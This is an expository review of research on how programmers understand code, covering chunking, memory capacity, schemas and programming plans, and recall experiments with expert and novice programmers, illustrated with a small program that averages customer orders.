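# Chunks, programming plans and expert schemas in understanding code

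## Memory, schemas and the relations inside a program

Program comprehension is working out what a piece of computer code does. Psychologists have studied it since the 1970s, and it takes up more than half of a programmer's day, according to the research review *Synthesizing Research on Programmers' Mental Models of Programs, Tasks and Concepts* (2022). It also suits the study of expertise because a program has an exact meaning, so an experimenter can check a reader's understanding against what the program does. Experienced programmers often see at a glance what a beginner has to work out line by line. One long-standing explanation is that experienced programmers read several statements as a single familiar unit.

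### A program of ten lines

A program is a list of instructions, or statements, that a computer carries out one at a time. The program below is in a simplified form of Python, a common programming language. It works on a list of the quantity each of a firm's clients ordered this month. It computes the average order over all clients and the average over only those who ordered something.

```
 1   clients = 0
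 2   total = 0
 3   inactive = 0
 4   for order in orders:
 5       clients = clients + 1
 6       total = total + order
 7       if order == 0:
 8           inactive = inactive + 1
 9   average_all = total / clients
10   average_active = total / (clients - inactive)
```

Each name, such as `total`, stands for a stored number. The sign `=` means "store the value on the right under the name on the left", so line 5 raises the stored number of clients by one rather than stating an equation. Line 4 opens a loop, and the indented lines 5 to 8 run once for every order in the list. Line 7 is a conditional that uses `==` to test whether two values are equal, and line 8 runs only if they are.

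Suppose three clients ordered 4, 0 and 8 units. The stored numbers then change as follows.

| After the order of | `clients` | `total` | `inactive` |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 4 | 0 |
| 0 | 2 | 4 | 1 |
| 8 | 3 | 12 | 1 |

Line 9 divides 12 by 3 and gives 4. Line 10 divides 12 by 2, because one of the three clients ordered nothing, and gives 6.

### Four relations and four layouts

A person can follow that arithmetic without knowing what line 3 is for. *Stimulus Structures and Mental Representations in Expert Comprehension of Computer Programs* (Pennington, 1986) uses a similar program in COBOL, an older programming language for business, to distinguish four kinds of relation that a reader has to recover.

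The listing is best at showing control flow, the order in which the statements run. A reader can follow it by going down the page and repeating the indented part. With the orders 4, 0 and 8, the computer reaches line 8 only once, on its second pass through the loop.

A single value is much harder to trace there. To follow `inactive`, a reader has to find where it starts (line 3), where it changes (line 8) and where it is used (line 10). This path of values from one statement to another is called data flow, and a different layout makes it easy to see.

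```
orders                   -> count            -> clients
orders                   -> add up           -> total
orders                   -> count the zeros  -> inactive
total, clients           -> divide           -> average_all
clients, inactive        -> subtract         -> ordering clients
total, ordering clients  -> divide           -> average_active
```

This version still shows some of the sequence, because a division cannot happen until both of its inputs exist. But a reader can no longer tell whether the program goes through the orders once or three times.

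Goals need a third layout, a hierarchy in which each goal stands above the smaller goals that serve it.

```
compute two averages
    average over all clients
        add up the orders
        count the clients
        divide
    average over clients who ordered
        add up the orders
        count the clients who ordered
        divide
```

The hierarchy shows the purpose of line 3, which counts the idle clients as a step towards counting the others, but it doesn't show the method. "Add up the orders" appears twice in the hierarchy, but the program does it only once, using lines 2 and 6 for both averages.

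The remaining relation links conditions to actions, and it fits a table.

| Condition | Action |
|---|---|
| An order remains and is above zero | Add 1 to `clients`; add the order to `total` |
| An order remains and is zero | The same, and add 1 to `inactive` |
| No order remains; someone ordered | Compute both averages |
| No order remains; nobody ordered | A division by zero stops the program |

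The last row shows a fault in the program that is easy to miss in the other layouts. If two clients both order nothing, line 10 divides by zero (2 − 2). But it is hard to tell from the table in what order things happen or what the program is for.

*Expert Programmer Comprehension of Computer Programs* (Pennington, 1986) applies the same analysis to a program that rearranges a table so that all codes of type A come before all codes of type B. One stored number both counts the A codes and marks where the next one goes, so the statements that do the counting are scattered among statements that keep track of the place. Pennington compares the layouts to an architect's floor plan and exterior drawing, each of which specifies some relations between the parts of a house and leaves others open. Recipes also leave some relations open. In Pennington's example of spaghetti carbonara, a cook who reads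 the steps in order has to work out that half the cheese goes into the egg mixture and half goes to the table.

These layouts describe the program's text. Pennington took them from formal analyses by computer scientists and did not claim that programmers hold any of them in memory. Experiments were needed to find out which layout a reader's understanding resembles, and they used the four relations as categories of test question.

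### How much a reader can hold

No single layout makes all four relations easy to see, so a reader has to keep some in mind while working out the rest. Psychologists distinguish short-term memory, which holds what a person is thinking about now, from long-term memory, which holds everything the person has learned. According to Finley's *Expanded taxonomies of human memory* (2025), material in short-term memory lasts about 15 to 20 seconds unless the person keeps rehearsing it. Long-term memory has no known practical size limit and can last a lifetime.

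The best-known estimate of short-term memory capacity comes from George Miller's *The Magical Number Seven, Plus or Minus Two* (1956). Miller considered whether the limit was a fixed amount of information, measured in bits, where one bit is enough to decide between two equally likely possibilities. A decimal digit carries about 3.3 bits, and people can repeat back about seven of them, or 23 bits in all. If capacity were fixed at 23 bits, people could repeat back 23 binary digits (each a 0 or a 1) but only two or three random English words, which carry about 10 bits each. In the experiment Miller reports, they managed about nine binary digits and about five words. The number of items changed little, while the information in them rose from about nine bits for the binary digits to about fifty for the words.

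Miller called these items chunks and admitted the term was loose. Five short words, for example, are also about fifteen speech sounds, but the words are the units because the listener has already learned them.

Since the limit applies to chunks, a person can remember more by packing more into each one. Miller describes a demonstration by Sidney Smith with strings such as 101000100111001110. Its eighteen digits were far more than any of Smith's subjects could recall after one hearing. Grouping the digits in threes and giving each possible group a name from 0 to 7 turns the string into 5 0 4 7 1 6, which most people can hold. Smith taught schemes of this kind to twenty people for five or ten minutes each. All of them improved, but by less than the arithmetic predicted, apparently because they lost the next group of digits while they were still translating the last. After drilling himself at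 length, Smith could repeat back about 40 binary digits. So a person has to know the pattern well enough to recognise it almost without effort.

Seven now looks too high to many psychologists. Cowan, in *The magical number 4 in short-term memory* (2001), treated Miller's figure as a rough estimate and a rhetorical device, and gathered evidence for a limit of three to five chunks. Some of the evidence comes from a task that leaves little time for regrouping. A person glimpses *N* coloured squares and then judges whether one of them has changed colour. If the person remembers *k* squares and guesses about the others, the rate of noticing real changes and the rate of correctly reporting no change add up to 1 + *k*/*N*. Hence

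*k* = *N* × (rate of noticed changes + rate of correct "no change" answers − 1).

With eight squares and rates of 0.7 and 0.8, *k* comes to 4. Researchers still disagree about working memory capacity. *Modelling Working Memory Capacity* (Morra, Patella and Muscella, 2024) compared the squares task with one that other theorists cite as evidence for a capacity of seven. The two estimates differed by only one unit when the squares appeared briefly, and Morra and colleagues suggest that people use the missing unit to keep in mind what they have to do.

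Whether memory holds seven chunks or four makes little difference to someone reading code, because ten separate statements exceed either limit. Even halfway through the loop, the reader has to keep track of three running values, the current order and their place in the text.

### Schemas

Smith learned his code on purpose, but much of the knowledge that lets people group things builds up from ordinary experience. Psychologists call an organised body of such knowledge a schema. Frederic Bartlett built a theory of memory on the idea in 1932. Brewer and Nakamura (1984), in *The Nature and Functions of Schemas*, read him as describing general, unconscious structures that the mind abstracts from many particular cases. Researchers still use the idea. *To update or to create?*, a review of research on memory networks, gives the example of an academic who can anticipate how a research talk will go.

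Schemas fill in what a person did not notice. Brewer and Nakamura cite an experiment in which people who had been in an office later recalled books or filing cabinets that were not there. People can also remember that the typewriter in the office was an Underwood, a detail they could not get from a general idea of an office. Memory must therefore combine the schema with some record of the particular visit.

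The idea of a schema as a form with blanks owes much to *A Framework for Representing Knowledge* (1974), by the artificial intelligence researcher Marvin Minsky. He complained that the "chunks" in most theories of thought were too small and had too little structure, and proposed a larger unit, the frame. A frame for a child's birthday party has a fixed part, true of every such party, and slots for whatever varies, such as the host and the present. A slot can have conditions, such as that the host must be a person or that the present must be worth something. It usually also has a default value, which is assumed until something in the situation replaces it. If too little fits, the person looks for another frame. Pennington gives the example of someone who assumes a story about a trip to France is about a holiday, then finds signs that the trip is for business and has to reinterpret what came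 before.

Knowledge about programs can take the same form. A schema for an average would have slots for a sum, a count and a division, with the condition that the sum and the count cover the same items. Its default might be to count everything. Line 9 of the orders program fits this default, but line 10 does not, and a hurried reader could mistake it for a repeat of line 9, much as the visitors remembered books in the office. The condition still holds on line 10, but only because an order of zero adds nothing to the total. Programming researchers call a schema for a stereotyped piece of code a programming plan.

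In *A critique of schemata as a theory of human story memory*, Thorndyke and Yekovich (1979) found schema theory plausible but so loosely constrained that it could accommodate many results after the fact. Brewer and Nakamura make a related complaint about Bartlett, whose subjects sometimes forgot the details that fitted no schema and sometimes remembered them very well. A useful theory has to predict which will happen. In programming, it has to predict which statements a reader will group together and what will go wrong when one of them is out of place.

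### Reading upward and reading downward

Readers can apply such knowledge in two directions. *Ivie* (2024), which presents a tool that explains newly generated code, describes bottom-up comprehension as grouping units of the code into larger and larger abstractions. In the orders program, lines 1 and 5 together count the clients, lines 2 and 6 keep a running total, and lines 3, 7 and 8 count the clients who ordered nothing. The reader combines these groups with lines 9 and 10 into two averages, and only then concludes that the program summarises a month's orders.

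In top-down comprehension, the reader starts with a guess about what the program does. *Source Code Comprehension* (2023) traces this model to Brooks, who in 1983 described readers as forming hypotheses, then testing and refining them until their relationship to the code became apparent. Someone who notices the name `average_active` may suspect that the program leaves idle clients out of a sales summary, and then look for the code that does so. The test for zero on line 7 would be a beacon, a recognisable feature that supports the guess.

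Programmers read code both top-down and bottom-up, and *Predicting Program Comprehension with Foundation Models of Human Cognition* (2026) describes them as switching with the task and context. The distinction between the two is not sharp. According to *Source Code Comprehension*, Wiedenbeck found in two experiments that beacons mainly help experienced developers, and considered beacons consistent with bottom-up reading because they link a guess to the text. The same work classes early research on programming plans as top-down. Yet recognising a plan is also a way of grouping statements, and it involves a small guess. For example, a reader sees `clients = 0`, suspects a counter, and looks for the line that adds one. The discussion below covers bottom-up reading, from statements to meaning, which includes small guesses like this one.

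What turns a handful of statements into a unit, and do experts remember programs in such units? What does a programming plan contain, and how much harder is a working program to understand when it departs from the usual plans or from the conventions of good style? Is the reader's finished mental picture organised by control flow or by goals, and where does the knowledge of plans come from? Similar questions arise in research on artificial neural networks, which acquire their behaviour by training on examples. Groups of connected components recur inside these networks, and researchers have no variable names or indentation to help interpret them. These recurring circuits may help researchers understand a network as plans help programmers understand a program, but whether they play the same role for the network itself is a separate question.

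## Chunking: how readers build meaning upward from statements

To turn statements into larger units, a reader needs some knowledge of programming and somewhere to put the pieces together. Shneiderman and Mayer (1979) described both in a single model in *Syntactic/Semantic Interactions in Programmer Behavior*. They intended the model to explain how people write, read, correct and change programs, and how they learn to do so.

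### Knowledge of a language and knowledge of programming

When someone reads a program, the code first enters short-term memory, where little analysis takes place. It then moves to working memory. Psychologists use that term in several ways, but Shneiderman and Mayer mean a store that holds information longer than short-term memory but not as long as long-term memory, and where people build things such as the solution to a problem. In working memory, the reader combines the code with two kinds of knowledge from long-term memory.

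Syntactic knowledge covers how a particular language is written, such as the format of a loop or the names of ready-made functions. These details are arbitrary, so people learn them by rote and forget them easily, and new details can interfere with old ones. Shneiderman and Mayer give the example of students who learned the language Fortran before Pascal. They found Pascal's assignment statements simple but often left out the colon and the semicolon. (Line 2 of the orders program would be `total := 0;` in Pascal.)

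Semantic knowledge covers programming concepts that hold in many languages, and it has several levels. At the lowest level, a programmer knows what an assignment statement does. Above that are small routines, such as adding up a list or swapping two stored values, and then whole methods, such as ways of sorting. The highest level covers application areas, such as airline reservations. People acquire semantic knowledge by solving problems and by connecting new ideas to ones they already have. This would explain why a second programming language is usually easier to learn than the first. Someone who understands loops only has to learn the new language's syntax for them. A language built on very different concepts, such as LISP, may be as hard to learn as a first one.

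The reader uses both kinds of knowledge to build a layered representation of the program in working memory, which Shneiderman and Mayer call its internal semantics. They compare this to Miller's chunking. The reader recognises what a group of statements does, treats the group as one unit, and combines such units into larger ones until the whole program makes sense. Some layers can be missing. For example, a reader may know that a program sorts records without knowing how, or understand every line without knowing what the program is for. Once the representation is complete, it should be hard to forget, and the reader should be able to explain the program or rewrite it in another language.

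### Chunking the orders program

The orders program needs three rounds of grouping.

| Level | What the reader has to keep in mind | Units |
|---|---|---|
| Statements | Lines 1 to 10 | 10 |
| Small routines | Count the clients (lines 1 and 5); add up the orders (2 and 6); count the idle clients (3, 7 and 8); repeat for every order (4); two divisions (9 and 10) | 6 |
| Calculations | Average over all clients; average over clients who ordered | 2 |
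| Whole program | Summary of a month's orders | 1 |

The reader first uses syntactic knowledge to understand the symbols and indentation, then semantic knowledge to group the lines. For example, once the reader has recognised lines 1 and 5 as a count, they can forget both lines and remember only "the number of clients".

At the next level, line 10 is harder to understand than line 9, because the reader first has to work out that `clients - inactive` is the number of clients who ordered something. Once the reader understands both averages, they can describe the program in one phrase.

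Six units are still more than the three to five that Cowan estimates short-term memory can hold. But the reader can finish the first average before thinking about idle clients. The reader then has to remember the number of clients and the sum of the orders, because the second average also uses them. This reuse makes a program harder to chunk than the binary digits in Smith's demonstration, where each digit belonged to one group and the groups stood side by side. The lines for the three tallies in the orders program are also interleaved, so a reader has to skip unrelated lines to put each tally together.

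Shneiderman and Mayer thought chunking would work best when a reader could tell what a group of statements does from those statements alone. They therefore favoured structured programming, a style that avoids arbitrary use of the GOTO statement, which sends the computer to another part of the program. Suppose line 8 were a GOTO to a line at the end of the program that added one to `inactive` and jumped back into the loop. The averages would be the same, but the reader would have to leave the loop to find out why the program tests for zero.

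### IF statements, modules and comments

Shneiderman and Mayer developed the model after several experiments, partly to explain why experienced programmers remembered working programs much better than shuffled ones. The early results therefore aren't independent tests of the model.

An early experiment compared two ways of writing a conditional in Fortran. A logical IF gives a condition and an action to take if it is true, much like lines 7 and 8 of the orders program. An arithmetic IF gives three places in the program, and the computer jumps to one of them depending on whether a quantity is negative, zero or positive. Twenty-four first-term students understood short programs better when the programs used the logical IF, while twenty-four advanced programmers did equally well with both. Shneiderman and Mayer concluded that the advanced group easily translated either form into the same meaning,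 while the novices were still struggling with the syntax. That is a reasonable reading, but the short programs may have been too easy for the advanced group to show a difference. Shneiderman and Mayer wanted to see whether the translation would break down in longer programs.

The model has a clearer implication for modules, the separate parts into which programmers often divide a program. If readers build chunks out of statements that share a function, dividing a program by function should help them understand it, and dividing it arbitrarily should hurt. An experiment tested this with two classes of students learning assembly languages, whose instructions stay close to the operations of a particular machine. Each student read one of three versions of a program and took a comprehension test marked out of 100.

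| Version of the program | 30 students, Texas Instruments 980A | 39 students, Control Data 6600 |
|---|---|---|
| Modules with a clear function | 89.5 | 47.8 |
| No modules | 77.3 | 60.8 |
| Arbitrary modules | 67.9 | 57.8 |

Each student in the first class read either a main program with three functional modules, a single sequence of 54 lines, or a main program with four arbitrary modules. The groups' averages followed the predicted order, but with only ten students per version the evidence is weak (p = .08). If the versions were equally easy, differences at least this large would still appear about 8% of the time, and researchers usually want that figure below 5%. However, some of the best students happened to get the arbitrary modules, which may have narrowed the gap.

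The second class did worst with the functional modules, although the differences were not statistically significant. Shneiderman and Mayer thought the students had trouble with the extra code that connects modules because the instructor had not emphasised modules or required them in homework. This explanation fits a model in which chunking depends on what the reader already knows, but they proposed it after seeing the results. The two classes were also learning different languages on different machines, so the results can't isolate the effect of teaching.

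Later work gave modules only qualified support. In *Representation of Information in Software and Data Bases*, Boehm-Davis, Holt and Koll (1987) had students and professionals modify three programs. Each program came in three designs: undivided, divided by function, or divided into objects, which are modules that keep the data about one thing together with the operations on it. The programs divided by function were the easiest to modify, the undivided ones were slightly harder, and the object-oriented ones were the hardest, although the researchers had expected more structure to help and the object-oriented design to be the best. Participants' comments suggested that the object-oriented design made them keep track of too much information passing between modules, so a division that makes one part easier to grasp can also make it harder to see how the parts fit together. The design affected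 professionals less than students, and it made no difference to students when the change was simple.

Shneiderman and Mayer did start from the model in a further experiment, on comments, which are notes in a program that the computer ignores. A comment such as "average the orders with and without idle clients" gives the reader a high-level chunk, while "add one to clients" beside line 5 only repeats the line. The model implies that the first kind should help readers and the second might hinder them.

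Two groups of 30 students received the same 26-line Fortran program with different comments. One group's version had a five-line summary at the top, and the other's had many comments spread through the code, each describing the next line or two. The students made three changes to the program, studied it for five more minutes, and then had ten minutes to write down as much of it as they could remember. The group with the summary did better on the memory test and on the two harder changes, while the two groups did about equally well on the easiest change.

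These differences were statistically significant, but Shneiderman and Mayer give no averages, so the size of the benefit is unclear. The versions also differed in the number and placement of their comments. Comments scattered through the code may have hurt simply by interrupting it.

In *Control Flow and Data Structure Documentation*, Shneiderman (1982) then tried other kinds of help with 57 students and a 223-line Pascal program for keeping lists. All the students got a description of the program's commands. One group also got pseudocode, an outline of the program's steps in abbreviated English, and another also got a diagram of how the program arranged its data. The diagram group scored significantly higher than both other groups and had the best average on every question, even those about procedural details. The pseudocode group did not do significantly better than the students who got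 only the commands.

That doesn't fit well with a simple version of the chunking account, because pseudocode is more or less a set of ready-made chunks, where one line might stand for several lines of Pascal. Perhaps the students could already work out those steps from the program, and needed a picture of the data the steps acted on.

The 1979 experiments used programs of a few dozen lines, and readers of longer programs may not try to chunk everything. *Expert Problem Solving Strategies for Program Comprehension* (Koenemann and Robertson, 1991) describes a study in which twelve experienced programmers thought aloud while modifying a 636-line program for formatting text. On average they looked at only a fifth of its procedures, the named parts that each do one job, and nobody studied more than about half of the code. They mostly used names to guess where the relevant code would be. They worked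 upward from the statements only in code that mattered directly to the change, or when they had no guess or a guess had failed. Shneiderman and Mayer's account, in which chunks grow until the reader understands the entire program, fits short programs better than large ones.

### Looking for chunking in the brain

Test scores measure how well someone understood a program but not how they came to understand it, so some researchers have also measured brain activity. In *Measuring Neural Efficiency of Program Comprehension*, Siegmund, Peitek and colleagues (2017) used functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which locates brain activity by detecting changes in blood oxygen. They scanned eleven people (five computer science students, three mathematics students and three professional programmers) in 14 sessions.

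In one task, participants worked out the output of short programs whose variable names gave no hint of their purpose, so they had to build up the meaning from the statements. A variable holding a reversed word, for example, was called `result` rather than `reversedWord`. In the other task, they judged whether a program did the same job as one they had studied just before the scan.

The second task produced less brain activity, which Siegmund and colleagues interpret as a sign of lower mental effort. Activity in Brodmann area 39, a region on each side of the brain, rose above the session's average when people worked from the statements and fell below it when they had familiar programs to compare. Earlier research had linked this region to combining information into a meaningful whole, so Siegmund and colleagues took its activity as evidence of chunking.

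This evidence is weak because the same region may also have a role in handling numbers, retrieving memories, paying attention and reasoning, and working out a program's output could easily involve all of these. Ivanova, Srikant and colleagues (2020), in *Comprehension of computer code relies primarily on domain-general executive brain regions*, give another reason for caution, since it is hard to infer one particular process from activity in general-purpose regions. The two tasks also differed in more than chunking, because one required an answer while the other could be done by recognising a familiar program. Siegmund and colleagues also found no difference in the pattern of activity between the recognition task and a search for missing semicolons and brackets.

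The experiment also varied the names and layout of the familiar programs, but neither scrambled names nor strange line breaks had a significant effect on brain activity. According to the paper's abstract, the results confirm that beacons make comprehension easier, but *Neural Efficiency of Top-Down Program Comprehension* (2018), a summary of the work, reports no significant effect of beacons. With eleven participants, the scans could easily have missed a modest effect.

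There is better evidence for the distinction between syntactic and semantic knowledge. In *Computer programmers show distinct, expertise-dependent brain responses*, programmers read code that sometimes broke the rules of syntax and sometimes contained an element with the wrong meaning. Their brains responded differently to the two kinds of violation, and the response to syntax violations was stronger in people with more expertise in the language. So syntactic knowledge may be more than rote detail that experts leave behind once they have grasped the meaning. But these responses concern the form of a statement and the meaning of its parts, which the reader has to deal with before grouping statements.

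Brain activity also carries information about what a whole piece of code does. *Expert Programmers Have Fine-Tuned Cortical Representations of Source Code* reports that a program's functional category could be identified from fMRI scans. In several brain regions, the identification was more accurate for people who were better at sorting programs into those categories. This fits the idea that experts represent code by its function, but it doesn't show how they get from the statements to the function.

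### Where a chunk begins and ends

Shneiderman and Mayer proposed a more direct test, in which people with different amounts of experience would mark the segments of a program with nested brackets down the left side of the page. More experienced programmers should draw more levels of brackets, because they can organise the program into a deeper hierarchy. Another suggestion was to have people insert blank cards into a program, as programs were then often kept on punched cards.

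No published study seems to have run the bracket test in that form. The closest is Robertson and Yu's *An Empirical Study of Plan-Based Representations of Pascal and Fortran Code* (1987), in which 15 Pascal programmers and 15 Fortran programmers each divided nine programs into major sections by drawing lines between statements. They then labelled the sections and divided them further. Robertson and Yu had predicted 72 boundaries from the goals of the programs. At least 60% of the programmers drew a line at 60 of these, but at only 3 of the 864 other possible places. Most of the programmers' labels described general functions, such as reading a file or printing results.

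Programmers therefore largely agree on the main parts of a program, at least when these parts follow one another on the page. But Robertson and Yu did not compare people with different amounts of experience or count levels of nesting, so the original prediction remains untested in this form.

The orders program shows a problem with the bracket test. A bracket around the client count would run from line 1 to line 5, and one around the sum of the orders from line 2 to line 6, so the two would cross and couldn't be nested. Someone who understood the program perfectly might just mark lines 1 to 3, 4 to 8 and 9 to 10. Rist used a freer method in a 1986 experiment that Robertson and Yu summarise, asking people to group lines that "did the same things". Novices grouped many more lines by syntax, for example putting assignment statements together, while experts grouped lines by function.

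Other researchers have tested the prediction about depth in different ways. In *Mental Representations of Programs by Novices and Experts*, Fix, Wiedenbeck and Scholtz (1993) gave 20 novices and 20 professionals 15 minutes to study a 135-line Pascal program and then took it away. The professionals averaged 6.03 out of 7 when asked which procedures used which others, and the novices averaged 3.40. The professionals also did better at writing the procedures' names into an outline of nested boxes, scoring 8.8 out of 9 to the novices' 6.7. The groups did not differ significantly when asked only to list the names, so the professionals' advantage was probably not just a better memory for names. They remembered the hierarchy better, but it was already present in the program's division into procedures, so they may not have built a deeper one of their own.

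Fix and colleagues also cite Holt, Boehm-Davis and Schultz, who found no significant difference in depth between experts and novices. The *Extended Online Appendix* to a systematic review describes their method. After modifying a program, people recalled its segments and the relationships between them, then arranged these on cards. The experts' arrangements were more complex after a difficult change than after a simple one. Depth may therefore depend on the task someone has just done with the program, as well as on experience.

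A less intrusive way to find chunk boundaries is to listen for pauses when people recall something, assuming they pause between chunks. McKeithen, Reitman and colleagues (1981) point out that the pauses vary too much from one attempt to the next. The pauses also reveal only one level of chunks, a serious limitation if experts put chunks inside larger chunks.

Eye movements can show which parts of a program people look at together. *Identifying Effective Program Comprehension Strategies through Gaze Transitions over Syntactic Elements* (2026) describes an approach that records moves between elements of the code instead of positions on the screen, and relates them to whether the reader understood the program. In the orders program, this could show a reader looking straight from line 1 to line 5. *From Tokens to Structure* (2026) uses chunking as part of the background to an experiment with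 53 people. It compares eye movements when code is already on the screen, when it appears character by character, and when it appears in structured units. Gaze alone can't show that a reader has recognised a group, because people may also look from one line to another when they are confused.

Even knowing exactly where a chunk begins and ends would not show what it contains. Shneiderman and Mayer thought that readers store a variable's meaning and how the program uses it, rather than its name. Yet in the experiment by Fix and colleagues, professionals were much better than novices at matching variable names to the procedures where they occurred, scoring 5.63 out of 10 compared with 1.65. So experts seem to remember some of the program's wording, or at least a way to recover it.

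It is also unclear what makes a reader form a chunk. Expertise is part of the answer, but explanations based on it can be circular. Vessey (1985), in *Expertise in debugging computer programs*, classified 16 programmers as experts or novices by how effectively they chunked the program they were debugging, so the experts in that study chunked well by definition. In the orders program, a reader might connect line 1 with line 5 because both contain the name `clients`, or because the reader knows that a value which starts at zero and goes up by one in a loop is usually a count. Shneiderman and Mayer's model allows both explanations, but it doesn't specify which features of the code or which knowledge the reader needs.

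## Recall experiments with experts and novices

Shneiderman and Mayer based their chunking model partly on experiments in which people studied a program and then wrote down as much of it as they could remember. The method came from research on chess. If experts remember far more than beginners when the material makes sense, but not when it is jumbled, they must be recognising patterns in the material rather than relying on a generally better memory.

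### Chess positions, real and random

Chase and Simon (1973), in *Perception in Chess*, followed up findings by the Dutch psychologist Adriaan de Groot, who had found that chess masters consider about as many moves as weaker players and look about as far ahead. But after seeing a position for five seconds, masters could rebuild it almost perfectly on an empty board. They lost this advantage when the pieces were placed at random.

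Chase and Simon repeated the test with a master, a Class A player (a strong amateur) and a beginner. In positions from the middle of real games, with 24 to 26 pieces on the board, the master placed about 16 pieces correctly at the first attempt, the Class A player about eight and the beginner about four. When the pieces were arranged randomly, all three did worse than the beginner had done on real positions, and playing strength made no difference.

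Chase and Simon proposed that masters see familiar groups of pieces, or chunks. A player who can place 20 pieces but can hold only about five chunks in short-term memory must be fitting four or five pieces into each. They suggested that short-term memory holds only a label for each chunk, which the player uses to retrieve the full pattern from long-term memory.

To find where one chunk ended and the next began, Chase and Simon also had the players copy a position that stayed in view. The players seldom paused for more than two seconds between pieces they placed after a single glance. When they looked back at the original, the gap averaged between 2.8 and 3.5 seconds. Chase and Simon therefore treated a two-second pause as a boundary between chunks in both the copying and memory tasks. *Expert Chess Memory*, a later test of the method, found this boundary robust, although its masters used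 much larger chunks than the master in the 1973 study.

Knowing which game a position came from added little to what the master could recall from the pattern of pieces alone. Of nine positions from a book of chess puzzles, the master recognised the games that four came from, and remembered 83% of the pieces in those four against 79% in the others.

### Shneiderman's shuffled programs

Shneiderman (1976), in *Exploratory Experiments in Programmer Behavior*, applied the chess recall method to Fortran with 79 people in four groups. Everyone studied a working program and a set of shuffled statements. Half saw the program first, and half saw the shuffled statements first. They had three minutes to study each page and four minutes to write it down from memory. A line counted only if it matched the original exactly and was in roughly the right place, so a line with 10 instead of 10.0 did not count.

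| Group | Correct lines, working program (of 20) | Correct lines, shuffled statements (of 17) |
|---|---|---|
| 42 people on the first day of a Fortran course | 7.1 | 4.1 |
| 10 people at the end of the course | 10.2 | 4.6 |
| 18 people taking more advanced courses | 12.7 | 5.4 |
| 9 graduate students and lecturers | 17.3 | 6.4 |

The working program resembled the orders program. It read forty numbers, compared each with a test value, and kept separate sums and counts for the small and large numbers. The most experienced group remembered nearly nine-tenths of it, while the beginners remembered about a third. Experience made a much smaller difference when the statements were shuffled.

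Shneiderman concluded that experienced programmers encode several statements, such as those that keep a running sum, as one chunk. Even people who knew no Fortran seemed to remember the program's first four lines as a unit, because each line set a variable to zero.

Critics pointed out that the two pages came from different programs of slightly different length. The shuffled statements came from a payroll calculation and had no opening run of similar lines. These differences could explain why everyone did better on the working program, but it is less obvious why they would help experienced people so much more than beginners.

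In a follow-up, Shneiderman used the same 74-line program in both orders. Sixteen people who had never programmed and sixteen experienced graduate students took part, and half of each group saw each order. They had 15 minutes to study the program and five to write down what they remembered.

| Group | Correct lines, working order | Correct lines, shuffled |
|---|---|---|
| Experienced students | 24.8 | 18.9 |
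| Non-programmers | 13.1 | 10.1 |

Shuffling the lines produced a statistically significant drop only in the experienced students' scores, which Shneiderman took as support for chunking. But both groups lost almost the same share of their score, 24% for the experienced students and 23% for the non-programmers. The experienced students also remembered nearly nine more lines than the non-programmers even when the lines were out of order. So the follow-up dealt with the criticism but lost most of the effect that made the first experiment persuasive. Shneiderman had hoped for stronger results and blamed the program's many CONTINUE statements, which people could write down repeatedly without following what the program did.

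### Which lines people remembered

McKeithen, Reitman and colleagues reported a stronger replication in *Knowledge Organization and Skill Differences in Computer Programmers* (1981). They tested 24 beginners starting a course in the language ALGOL W, 23 intermediates who had just finished one, and six experts who taught the language. Half of each group saw a 31-line program in its normal order, and half saw the same lines scrambled. Everyone had five rounds, each with two minutes to study the program and three to write down what they remembered.

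The experts remembered more of the normal program than the beginners did, but not significantly more of the scrambled one. Their lead on the normal program grew over the five rounds, whereas in chess most of the difference appears on the first attempt. McKeithen and colleagues suggest that a chess player can recognise patterns at a glance, while a programmer needs several readings to work out what the parts of a program do.

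They also reported who remembered each line. The table gives the number of people who wrote five of the lines correctly in the last round.

| What the line does | Experts (of 3) | Intermediates (of 12) | Beginners (of 12) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opens a loop | 3 | 10 | 0 |
| Opens a second loop inside the first | 3 | 11 | 2 |
| Starts an exchange by setting one value aside | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Copies a second value into the first one's place | 2 | 1 | 0 |
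| Puts the saved value in the second one's place | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Almost everyone with some training remembered the pair of loops, which read in a table of data, but almost no beginners did. McKeithen and colleagues concluded that experts had used such lines many times and recognised them as a chunk. There were only three experts per version, though, so one person could change the results considerably.

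### Finding groups in the order of recall

McKeithen and colleagues ran a second experiment on how people organise programming terms, because the number of lines people recall doesn't show how they group them in memory. Eight experts, six intermediates and eight beginners learned 21 ALGOL W keywords from a shuffled pack of cards. Once they knew the list perfectly, they recited it 25 times, and in 21 of those they had to start from a particular word.

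The analysis assumes that people finish one chunk before starting the next, so a set of words is a chunk if a person recalls them next to each other every time. For example, if someone recites five words three times, two words that are adjacent in all three recitations form a chunk.

| Attempt | Order |
|---|---|
| 1 | IF, THEN, ELSE, WHILE, DO |
| 2 | WHILE, DO, IF, THEN, ELSE |
| 3 | DO, WHILE, IF, THEN, ELSE |

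IF, THEN and ELSE always stay together in the same order, but WHILE and DO stay together in either order. The method can also find chunks inside larger chunks.

The beginners often grouped words by first letter or length, or made little stories out of them, such as "TRUE IS REAL THEN FALSE". The experts grouped words that work together in a program. IF, THEN and ELSE formed a chunk for 88% of the experts, 50% of the intermediates and 12% of the beginners. All the experts grouped CASE with OF, and no beginner did.

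The experts' groupings were also more alike. On a scale from 0 (identical chunks) to 1 (no chunks in common), the average distance was 0.52 between experts and 0.81 between beginners. But the experts' groupings did not have significantly more organisation than the beginners', and they were not significantly deeper, with an average of 2.26 levels against 1.88. Shneiderman and Mayer had expected programmers to form more levels with experience. However, a list of keywords may give people little reason to build a hierarchy, and the chunks people use for a vocabulary may differ from those they form while reading a program.

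McKeithen and colleagues also warned that they had found only a correlation. Useful groupings might make someone an expert, or years of programming might produce the groupings.

### Experts who sort out a shuffled program

In 1981, Adelson studied how people organise code in memory by showing experts and novices lines of code one at a time, in random order, for 20 seconds each. *Experts’ memory superiority for domain-specific random material generalizes across fields of expertise* (Sala and Gobet, 2016) reports that the experiment had only ten participants. The *Extended Online Appendix* reports that novices organised the lines by syntax in recall, while experts organised them by their function in a program.

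Shuffling a program's lines does not always destroy its structure. A line such as `total = total + order` still has meaning on its own, and the name `total` links it to other lines wherever they are. An expert with enough time can use these clues to put the program back together. This makes shuffled code a less thorough control than a chessboard with randomly placed pieces that players see for five seconds.

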